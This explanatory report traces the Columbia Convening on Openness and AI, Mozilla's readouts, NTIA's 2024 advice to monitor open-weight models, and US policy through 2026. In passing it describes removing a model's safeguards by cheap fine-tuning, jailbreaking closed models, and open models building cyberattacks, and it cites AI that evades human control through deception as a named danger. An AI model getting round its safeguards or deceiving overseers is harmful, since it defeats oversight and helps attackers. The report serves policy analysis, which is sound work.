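# The Columbia Convening on Openness and AI and the NTIA inquiry into open model weights

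## What NTIA was asked in 2024 about open model weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advised the federal government to monitor powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download, but not to restrict them for now. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it outputs. NTIA gave this advice in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the President that followed a month-long public consultation.

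Three days after the consultation opened, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together over 40 people to discuss what openness should mean for AI. Mozilla later published a policy readout of the discussions, and it also filed its own comment with NTIA. NTIA's report cites that comment in six of its 286 endnotes, but no endnote mentions the convening.

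### What changes when a developer releases weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a user's question. A training program adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Producing good weights can be very expensive (about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, by the figure NTIA used), but copying them is as easy as copying a file.

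Many developers keep that file private. ChatGPT users, for instance, type into a web page or send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes the weights no longer controls where the model runs. By 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and several others had released open-weight models, though not always their most advanced ones.

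Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. Fine-tuning can make a model work better in a language that the original training data barely covered, but it can also remove safeguards. NTIA pointed to an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without hurting its performance. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning them through an API. But a company that hosts its own model can screen what customers send, and such defences do not work reliably once the weights are public.

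The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, because it runs on their own machines or on cloud computers they rent. This helps hospitals and banks, whose confidential data never reaches the developer, but it also helps criminals and spies. OpenAI told NTIA that, together with Microsoft, it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware.

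No one can take a release back, either. A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can pass them on. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Takedown requests may work better against very large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres.

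An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Someone who has only a model's weights can run and adapt the model but cannot inspect its training data or repeat the training, and the licence may forbid certain uses. NTIA's consultation document, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), treated weights as one of several components, including training data and code, that a developer may each publish or withhold. NTIA acknowledged that "openness" had no agreed definition and described a gradient from fully closed to fully open. In its later report, it used the term "open foundation model" for any model with public weights, whatever else the developer had released.

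### Marginal risk

NTIA looked at marginal risk to judge whether open weights called for special rules. Marginal risk is the added risk from releasing weights, beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose.

Suppose a fraudster wants to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. The fraudster can find examples to copy with a search engine. A closed model can write better ones, but it may refuse, and the company that runs it can close the fraudster's account. An open model without its safeguards writes them on demand, with nobody monitoring its use. The marginal risk of the open model is the extra fraud it makes possible compared with the search engine and the closed model. If the fraudster would have done just as well with either of those, the marginal risk is zero, however much harm the emails do.

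NTIA turned the idea into three conditions, which it applied to benefits as well as risks:

1. The risk is greater for models with public weights than for comparable models without them.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above what models already in circulation make possible.

The last condition matters mainly for proposals to restrict weights, since a restriction cannot recall files that people already hold. But every powerful release raises the baseline for judging the next one, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking serious. NTIA added, however, that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, equally unsafe one.

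Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, and their findings are only a limited guide to the next release. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a risk serious enough to justify restrictions might come only after developers had released the models that pose it.

### Executive Order 14110 and NTIA's role

NTIA took up open model weights on President Joe Biden's instructions. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on AI for the whole federal government. (Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) Section 4.6 concerns models with widely available weights, which it describes as having "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through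 the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report back. The consultation had to cover the danger of people fine-tuning models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both.

Section 4.6 applies only to "dual-use foundation models", which must meet every part of the order's definition. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights, and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to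 security, the economy or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets the definition still counts if it has safeguards against such uses.

NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the minimum for the size test and conceded that many capable open-weight models fell below it. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, but only the older model is large enough to qualify. Evo, a DNA-trained model that worried some biosecurity experts, has about 7 billion parameters. NTIA had anticipated some of this in the consultation and also invited comments on models outside the definition.

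By law, NTIA is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, and much of its work concerns broadband access and radio spectrum. It does not regulate AI companies, and Section 4.6 did not give it power to ban or license a model. If NTIA had recommended restrictions, other parts of government would have had to impose them. It mentioned export-control law and new legislation from Congress as possible ways to do this.

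### The request for comment

NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024. It contains nine numbered questions, with 39 lettered sub-questions beneath them.

In question 1, NTIA asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and whether weights should count as widely available once a set number of entities, such as 10,000 or a million, had them. It also asked for estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Questions 2 and 3 cover the risks and benefits of public weights compared with closed models, in areas such as privacy, civil rights, competition, scientific research and national security. In question 4, NTIA asked whether releasing other components along with the weights would change the balance of risks and benefits.

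In question 5, on technical issues, NTIA asked which evaluations can reveal a model's risks before release, whether any safeguard can survive release, and whether there is a way to regain control of weights that have already spread, and at what cost. Question 6 covered legal and business issues, including the lessons of open-source software and the trouble that incompatible licences might cause. Question 7, on governance, was the longest, with ten parts. NTIA asked what role the US government should play in supporting or restricting the availability of weights, whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fail safety standards, and whether particular people or organisations should be denied access altogether. In question 8, it asked about rules that would still make sense as the technology changed, and whether the order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations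 would remain a useful gauge of risk. In question 9, it invited comments on anything it had missed.

In question 2(d), NTIA asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". This is the comparison behind the term "marginal risk", although the term does not appear in the request. NTIA also raised the release of components other than the weights three times. Two of the main themes in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) are marginal risk and openness throughout the AI stack, meaning all the parts of an AI system, from data and hardware to user interfaces. Both were already in NTIA's questions before the participants met, which matters when judging the convening's influence. By March, Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, was using the term himself, and CDO Magazine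 quoted him asking how "those marginal risks" compare with closed models.

Davidson also spoke of a tight deadline. Commenters had 30 days, until 27 March, as Milner, Brennan and colleagues told clients of the law firm Hogan Lovells. NTIA received 332 written comments from developers of open and closed models, including Meta and OpenAI, and from civil-liberties groups, universities, think tanks and trade associations. It also held two public events and spoke to stakeholders separately, and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent a response dated May, after the deadline. An argument could therefore reach the report's drafters without appearing in the endnotes.

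### The order of events

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, drafted a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*. Nearly 50 organisations and academics signed the letter, *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), which is dated 25 March. Two days later, Mozilla (2024) announced that it had also filed its own comment. It offered the convening's two readouts, one technical and one on policy, as a resource for the NTIA consultation.

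| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 26 February 2024 | NTIA publishes the request for comment |
| 29 February 2024 | The Columbia Convening meets |
| 25 March 2024 | Mozilla, CDT and other signatories send the joint letter |
| 27 March 2024 | Comments are due; the policy readout bears this date |
| 21 May 2024 | Mozilla announces the convening's framework paper on openness across the AI stack |
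| 30 July 2024 | NTIA publishes its report |

The original publication date given on Mozilla's post introducing the convening, 6 May, looks wrong. In the post, Mozilla called for more submissions to NTIA's consultation, which had closed almost six weeks earlier, so the text was probably written in March or before.

NTIA published its questions before the convening met, so the convening cannot have shaped them. Participants then had four weeks to draw on the discussion in their own comments. The policy readout is dated the day of the comment deadline, so few commenters can have used it, but NTIA's staff had another four months to read it before the report. The framework paper was published eight weeks after the deadline and ten weeks before the report.

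## The Columbia Convening and what its policy readout recommends

Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics had publicly supported openness in AI before they called the February 2024 meeting. In October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, they coordinated an open letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, that described openness as "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety and security. *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) dates the start of the convening series to that letter.

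The meeting had the narrower purpose of creating a framework that both developers and lawmakers could use, because definitions of open-source software do not carry over easily to AI models. Udbhav Tiwari, who worked on product policy at Mozilla, said in *A Fireside Chat* (2024), an interview for the industry group OpenUK, that another reason was that people who cared about openness in AI held many different positions and were not talking to each other. A small group wrote a background paper in advance, and the participants met for a day.

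Mozilla listed 44 participants, 11 of them with titles at Mozilla or one of its offshoots. Several came from companies with a stake in open AI, such as Meta (which sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun), IBM, Hugging Face and GitHub. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, two non-profit labs that publish training data and code as well as weights, also took part. So did CDT and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any government agency.

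Some participants favoured releasing models in stages, while others wanted every part of an AI system to be as open as possible. Tiwari was surprised by how much they agreed on, but they disagreed about training data. Some thought a developer had to publish the data itself before calling a model open source, while others would have accepted a list of its contents.

### The benefits and drawbacks of openness

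Tiwari wrote the 11-page *Policy Readout* (2024) to report the discussions to policymakers. Three other participants reviewed it: Kevin Klyman, an AI policy researcher at Stanford; Madhulika Srikumar of the non-profit Partnership on AI; and Stefano Maffulli, executive director of the Open Source Initiative. Tiwari mostly attributes views to "participants" in general, so it is hard to tell how many people backed a particular recommendation.

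Tiwari starts with ten benefits of openness. Four concern scrutiny: outsiders can audit AI systems for bias and find security flaws, regulators get better tools, and people can more easily challenge decisions that harm them. In research and development, openness makes results easier to reproduce, helps developers work together and spreads methods that use less energy. He also expects more competition and lower costs for buyers, who would depend less on a single supplier. Finally, he argues that open development brings in more diverse data and perspectives, which makes models less biased.

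Tiwari cites no studies for these benefits, and public weights alone would only partly deliver some of them. Researchers need access to training data to check it for bias. If a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, the applicant needs the bank to explain and reconsider the decision, and the bank can refuse even if anyone can download its model.

Tiwari's framework does allow for this, because he treats openness as a separate choice for each of six components of the AI stack. He gives benefits and drawbacks for each component, and the table below has a selection.

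| Component | What it includes | A benefit of openness | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs for preparing data, training and running a model | Others can reproduce and check the work | People may use the tools maliciously |
| Datasets | Data for training, fine-tuning and evaluation | Researchers can look for bias | Personal information may leak |
| Weights | Finished models, adapters and copies saved during training | Researchers can test and study the model | Someone may alter the weights maliciously |
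| Documentation | Descriptions of data and models, test results | Users can compare models fairly | Users may trust a system too much |
| Distribution | Licence, type of release, rules on use | Staged releases allow scrutiny at each step | Strict terms may deter safety research |
| Guardrails | Safety training, filters, system prompts | Outsiders can test the protections | Attackers may learn how to get around them |

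The weights row covers finished models, adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior, and reward models, which score another model's answers during training. According to Tiwari, open weights benefit developers, who can build on each other's models and adapt them to more languages and cultures, and let outsiders audit the models. Researchers can also compare the efficiency of different designs and trace how a model's internal calculations produce its output, a practice called mechanistic interpretability.

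The row lists only two drawbacks, both vague. One is that malicious changes to the weights could "compromise model integrity", which might mean removing a model's safeguards or planting a hidden flaw before passing the model on. The other is "unauthorised use and exploitation", which is hard to apply to a model whose licence lets anyone use it for anything. Tiwari does not mention that a developer cannot recall published weights or see what people do with them, although these were among the main reasons for treating weights as a special case.

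Similarly, the guardrails row lists drawbacks involving attackers who study the protections and find ways around them, but omits people who have the weights and remove the protections altogether.

### The recommendations

Tiwari makes 13 recommendations under three headings: facilitating openness, addressing risks and ethical concerns, and industrial policy.

To facilitate openness, Tiwari wants governments to support community-led work on standard definitions, with criteria such as the right to modify and redistribute a system. These definitions would matter most if lawmakers gave open models lighter legal duties, because they would then determine which developers qualified. He also wants regulation to encourage developers to disclose their training datasets, algorithms, impact assessments and safety audits. He calls for new antitrust rules and public funding for open research. He also wants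 governments to invest in supercomputing centres and work with companies to give more researchers and small businesses access to cloud computing, though he warns that such deals could entrench the largest cloud providers.

Tiwari's recommendations on risk would mean more regulation. He wants the law to require an assessment of privacy, security, safety and human rights before the widespread deployment of "certain AI applications", which he does not name. Regulators would review the assessments and enforce the rules. He also wants a standard framework for independent audits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The framework could start as voluntary national guidance, but he thinks countries should eventually coordinate their frameworks and make them binding. Other proposals cover privacy law and international standards.

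It is unclear how the mandatory assessments would apply to a release of weights. A hospital introducing a diagnostic system has a particular use to assess, but a developer that uploads a general-purpose model may have no particular use in mind and may never hear about the riskiest uses.

Tiwari wants liability law to distinguish between the people who develop an AI system and those who deploy it. He does not say how to divide responsibility when, for example, one company publishes a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells a product that harms someone. Mozilla acknowledged in its post introducing the convening that this question needed more research.

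The industrial-policy section covers public funding for research, education and training, public involvement in AI policy, and changes to intellectual-property law that would make open licensing easier. Together, the recommendations are not a case for leaving open AI alone. In the OpenUK interview, Tiwari said people agreed that open source should not be a way to avoid regulatory obligations.

### What the readout leaves out

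Tiwari takes no position on whether governments should restrict access to weights, and he doesn't mention NTIA or marginal risk. He also doesn't discuss biological, chemical or cyber weapons, although the executive order had named such dangers. NTIA's staff could find arguments for openness in the readout, but little help in deciding when a model might be too dangerous to release.

Mozilla addressed NTIA's questions more directly in its introductory post. It described comparing the marginal risk of open and closed systems as "one promising approach to bringing rigor" to the debate, and it asked for more submissions to the consultation. Mozilla's publication record dates the post to 6 March, which gave readers three weeks to respond. Mozilla also made a historical argument against restrictions, writing that export controls on the encryption in early web browsers had proved counterproductive.

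Mozilla released the readouts on 27 March. Its announcement, *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI* (2024), recommended the policy readout to officials working on the details of openness policy, and in the same passage linked to Mozilla's page about the joint letter to the Commerce Secretary. Mozilla therefore connected the readout with the inquiry, though Tiwari had not done so in the readout itself.

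### The technical readout and the framework paper

Nik Marda, who worked on AI governance at Mozilla, wrote the companion brief for developers, *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024). He describes three ways to measure openness. Some researchers place AI systems on a gradient from closed to open, some award points for elements such as published data or documentation, and others draw a single line between open and closed. In *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available*, the Open Source Initiative, which was then drafting a definition of open-source AI, favours a single line.

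Marda also points out that some benefits depend on opening several components together. To reproduce research, for instance, other scientists may need the code, the data and the weights. This is a practical objection to any policy that covers only weights. His long appendix describes only the benefits of opening each component, but he acknowledges this and adds that it does not mean there are no risks.

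The framework paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), followed on 21 May. It distinguishes an AI model, which consists of data, code and weights, from an AI system. The system also includes the product that people use, with its interface and instructions to the model, and the underlying hardware and software. Documentation, licences and safeguards can apply to any of these parts. The framework is descriptive, and the authors deliberately set no minimum that a developer must publish to count as open.

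They use the distinction to argue that nobody can judge safety from the model alone. A model asked to write a polite email about an overdue invoice cannot check whether the invoice exists. The company that runs the email service can see that the same customer has sent the message to 10,000 strangers, and can block the account. On this view, governments should focus more on where people use AI and less on the release of models.

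The argument is weaker for someone who downloads a model in order to misuse it, because that person builds the system and decides which safeguards it has. In an appendix on debated topics, Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge that removing guardrails from open-weight models is cheap and ask how to deal with people who do it. They also leave open whether developers should release the most advanced models at all. The policy readout does not discuss any of these issues.

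The paper also discusses marginal risk, which Tiwari had left out. It summarises a method that Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who attended the convening, had published with colleagues that February. An analyst first specifies a threat, then examines the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, works out how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of open models and often found the evidence lacking.

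According to a footnote in the paper, submissions to NTIA from CDT, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla refer to the convening's work. All four organisations had sent people to the meeting. The journal *Communications of the ACM* later published a version of the framework, as Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* reports.

### Did a meeting of advocates understate the risks?

There are good reasons to suspect that it did. The organisers had publicly declared openness good for safety, and they invited people who worked on it. Many of the participants' employers would have lost out if the government had restricted open models. Tiwari said in the OpenUK interview that studies finding open-source AI too risky "often lack objectivity", and that open models posed very few major risks that the internet did not already pose. He gave no evidence there for this claim about marginal risk, and the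 short list of drawbacks in his readout reads as if he had taken it for granted.

Mozilla and Columbia held a second convening, on openness and safety, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The participants included people from Google DeepMind, the US AI Safety Institute and the French government (Mozilla, *A different take on AI safety*, 2024). Twelve of the experts had spent six weeks working on a 40-page background document.

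In the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) responds to the objection by arguing that the debate about openness has focused mostly on people who set out to do harm and too little on careless use and well-meaning developers who deploy systems that are not ready. One of its examples is transcription software that doctors use to record consultations, which has inserted racial commentary and invented treatments into patients' records. Open tools could help with such failures, because more people could test the software and adapt its safeguards to local needs.

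François and colleagues also report that existing safeguards are poor. They found no open benchmark for testing a model on child safety. Most of the filters they compared work only on text, and many only in English. Their inventory includes a technique for making an open model's safeguards harder to remove, but they describe most training methods against jailbreaking as research projects not ready for general use. They also warn about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. For example, a bank's monitoring system might flag a transfer of $30,000 but miss an agent that makes three transfers of $9,999 in the middle of the night.

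This is a much fuller account of risk than the policy readout, and it led Columbia and Mozilla to launch ROOST, a project that builds open-source safety tools. But it addresses only part of the objection. François and colleagues studied only unintentional harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and largely left out attacks by capable adversaries. Their scope does include an unskilled person who asks a model for help with a weapon, one of the dangers that the executive order described. But the filters they recommend for such requests do not stop someone who downloads the weights and runs the model without the filters. The second convening took place almost four months after NTIA had published its report, too late to fill the gaps in the first convening's contribution to the inquiry.

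## What NTIA's July 2024 report advised and what followed

Unlike Tiwari, NTIA had to take a position on whether the government should restrict model weights. NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it went beyond what was possible with closed models, other technology and weights already in circulation. It conceded that all three conditions were hard to check with the evidence available in 2024, which shaped both its findings and its advice.

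### Risks and benefits in 2024

NTIA concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It thought this could change once models reasoned better over several steps or learned from confidential data. Even then, someone with good instructions would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA treated biological design tools as a separate concern because they can produce new information, such as a novel DNA sequence, while a language model mostly reproduces existing knowledge.

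NTIA was also unsure how much open models would add to the risk of cyberattacks. Criminals could use them to write malware or look for software flaws, but free tools such as Metasploit, a kit for testing known attacks, were already available. Experienced hackers might see no reason to switch. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and similar deception. Open models also help defenders, who can adapt them to detect attacks.

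NTIA's clearest evidence of harm concerned sexual imagery. It found that open models had increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of fake intimate images of real people. Anyone with a set of pictures can fine-tune an open image model to make such material, in quantities that overwhelm police and platform moderators. But Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models involved, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the minimum for a dual-use foundation model under NTIA's reading of the executive order. A restriction on dual-use foundation models therefore would not have covered it.

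NTIA doubted that open weights would greatly change competition among the companies training the most advanced models, because so few companies can afford to train them. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for the National AI Research Resource, a public computing programme, was $2.6 billion over six years. Benefits were more likely for businesses that build products on top of a model, since a start-up with its own copy of the weights does not depend on a supplier that might cut it off. But NTIA warned that a market full of such products could look more competitive than it was.

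Many American open models were then better than most closed models from other countries. NTIA also worried that rival states would use them for military and intelligence work, and so get around US limits on chip exports. But foreign developers who built on American models would have less reason to use models from rival states.

NTIA did not try to decide whether open models did more harm than good overall, because it judged that models were changing too fast for anyone to tell.

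### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restrictions could include bans on publishing certain weights, export controls, licences, or a rule requiring developers to widen access in stages. They might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who would misuse it. But they would hamper research into safety and bias, and would achieve little if developers in other countries published equally capable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found it protects open-source software.

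Promoting openness could mean subsidies and favourable procurement rules, or leaving the market alone. This approach would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would make the government less able to understand new risks or respond to them.

Monitoring also had drawbacks. It would require expert staff in many agencies, and reporting duties would burden small companies most. NTIA acknowledged that a badly run programme could spend public money without reducing risk much.

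NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have prevented some of the research needed to find out. NTIA advised the government to preserve the option of restricting future models. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) emphasized its support for openness but still listed restrictions on access among the steps the government might take later.

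A government can lift a restriction on a harmless model, but it cannot recall a dangerous one once its weights are released. NTIA's case for waiting therefore depends on how well and how quickly the government can monitor the risks, and NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of them.

### Collect, evaluate, act

In the first of NTIA's three steps, the government would collect evidence by funding research, setting standards for audits and, where the law allowed, requiring audits of some closed models. For each risk, it would keep indicators, a threshold for each one and a list of possible responses. Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as the number of people using a system.

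In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. In the third step, they would act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They might restrict access to a class of models, but NTIA expected that in many cases another measure would work better, such as controls on laboratory materials or better filters for phishing emails.

An appendix illustrates the process with a grid for a single scenario, in which AI makes it easier for a malicious person to build a weapon. The columns show how much expertise the person needs, and the rows show how hard the materials are to get. The numbers stand for possible responses:

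- 0: do nothing
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models
- 2: restrict specific materials
- 3: add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data, such as biological data, through an API

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
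| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose tests show that a person with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon with a language model's help, using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The grid entry is "1 or 2", so the responsible agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it regulates the supplier heavily, the case moves to the bottom row, where the entry for the same person is 0. But if a later model is good enough to guide a hobbyist, the entry in that row becomes 1. The materials are already tightly controlled, so restricting models is the only response left.

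NTIA offered the grid as an example of how to make decisions and did not propose adopting its thresholds. The grid also leaves out marginal risk, since it does not account for whether a closed model or an existing open one would give the same help. An agency would have to determine that separately before it could justify a rule aimed at new open weights.

### The danger of finding out too late

NTIA conceded the main objection to its advice, which is that evidence of danger may emerge only after someone has released the weights. In response, it proposed using closed models as an early warning, because the capabilities of the most advanced ones tend to appear in open models months or years later.

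NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". If a closed model became able to write working cyberattacks, for instance, government testers would notice and estimate how soon an open model could do the same. Officials would have that long to decide on a restriction or prepare defences. NTIA also wanted the government to define which models should be tested before their developers released the weights.

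This is a reasonable answer as long as the government has enough time to act. NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the report, and a restriction would have needed further legal work. The government also needs legal authority over the developer. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones, but this looked like a smaller problem in 2024, when American open models were in the lead, than it does now.

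### Federal policy under Trump

Donald Trump rescinded the executive order behind NTIA's inquiry less than six months after the report, and his administration was free to ignore the advice.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, came closer to the option of promoting openness. It let developers choose between open and closed release and called for a supportive environment for open models, which the White House considered valuable to innovation and to American influence abroad. It directed NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. But it also kept part of the monitoring approach by providing for government testing of advanced models for national security risks.

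Responsibility for the testing went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which was already planning to test leading models when NTIA wrote its report. CAISI's later work matches some of NTIA's recommendations, but it would probably have done much of that work without the report.

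### How far open models lag behind

CAISI has measured something close to the policymaking runway. In November 2025, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model was the most capable from China at its release but behind leading American models (CAISI, 2025). In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the most capable models available (CAISI, 2026).

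CAISI compares models using a statistical method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates both values from the models' results and converts ability to a scale on which each 200-point increase triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

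The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model was about level with American models released two months earlier. When CAISI added non-public tests and others that DeepSeek had not reported, the gap grew to eight months. On one non-public test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

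Other organisations have found shorter lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured it for cyber skills.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
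| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and the frontier, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether the gap is widening or narrowing overall. UK AISI did find a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had found in earlier internal tests. All the estimates in the table are shorter than the nine months NTIA's inquiry took.

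The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment three weeks later, too late to inform any decision about the release. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

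Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in tests before the planned release of the weights, the model performed well below the most recent frontier models. This is close to the pre-release testing that NTIA had wanted, although the US government had no evident way to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights if the results had been worse.

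The government has therefore done much of the measuring that NTIA recommended, but it has done much less to link those measurements to action. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation gives no score at which officials would consider a restriction or another response. Its tests covered cyber skills, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics, but not abusive imagery, where NTIA had found the clearest marginal risk.

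### Open weights and federal policy in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security risks, and testing before release was a central part of it. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the resulting framework asks developers of closed American models with leading cyber capabilities to submit them voluntarily, but exempts American open-weight models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

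Testing the leading closed models fits NTIA's idea of an early warning. The exemption fits its advice less well, since NTIA had wanted some models tested before developers released their weights. The exemption may matter little while American open models trail the closed ones, but the framework would not cover one that overtook them.

Evidence of risk has grown since NTIA found the effect on cyberattacks unclear. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users in an update, which gave attackers time to exploit the flaws. The experiment shows that an open model has a serious capability, but the marginal risk also depends on how easily an attacker could get the same help from a closed model.

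Congress has concentrated on Chinese models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, after a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative. NTIA had worried about the reverse, that China would build on American models.

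The committees also argued that it was no longer safe to assume China lagged by six months in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months is a little longer, but it covers a broader set of cyber skills. By either figure, officials would have had about half a year to prepare.

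The committees' recommendations include building American alternatives, finding out which models companies use, sharing information about threats and working with allies on lasting rules. Much of this is monitoring and promotion, which NTIA had considered alongside restriction.

Industry has campaigned against going further. In July, Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026) reported on an open letter in which technology companies argued that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also acknowledges "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control after release. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar argument against rules that penalise open models. On 2 December the Business Software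 Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

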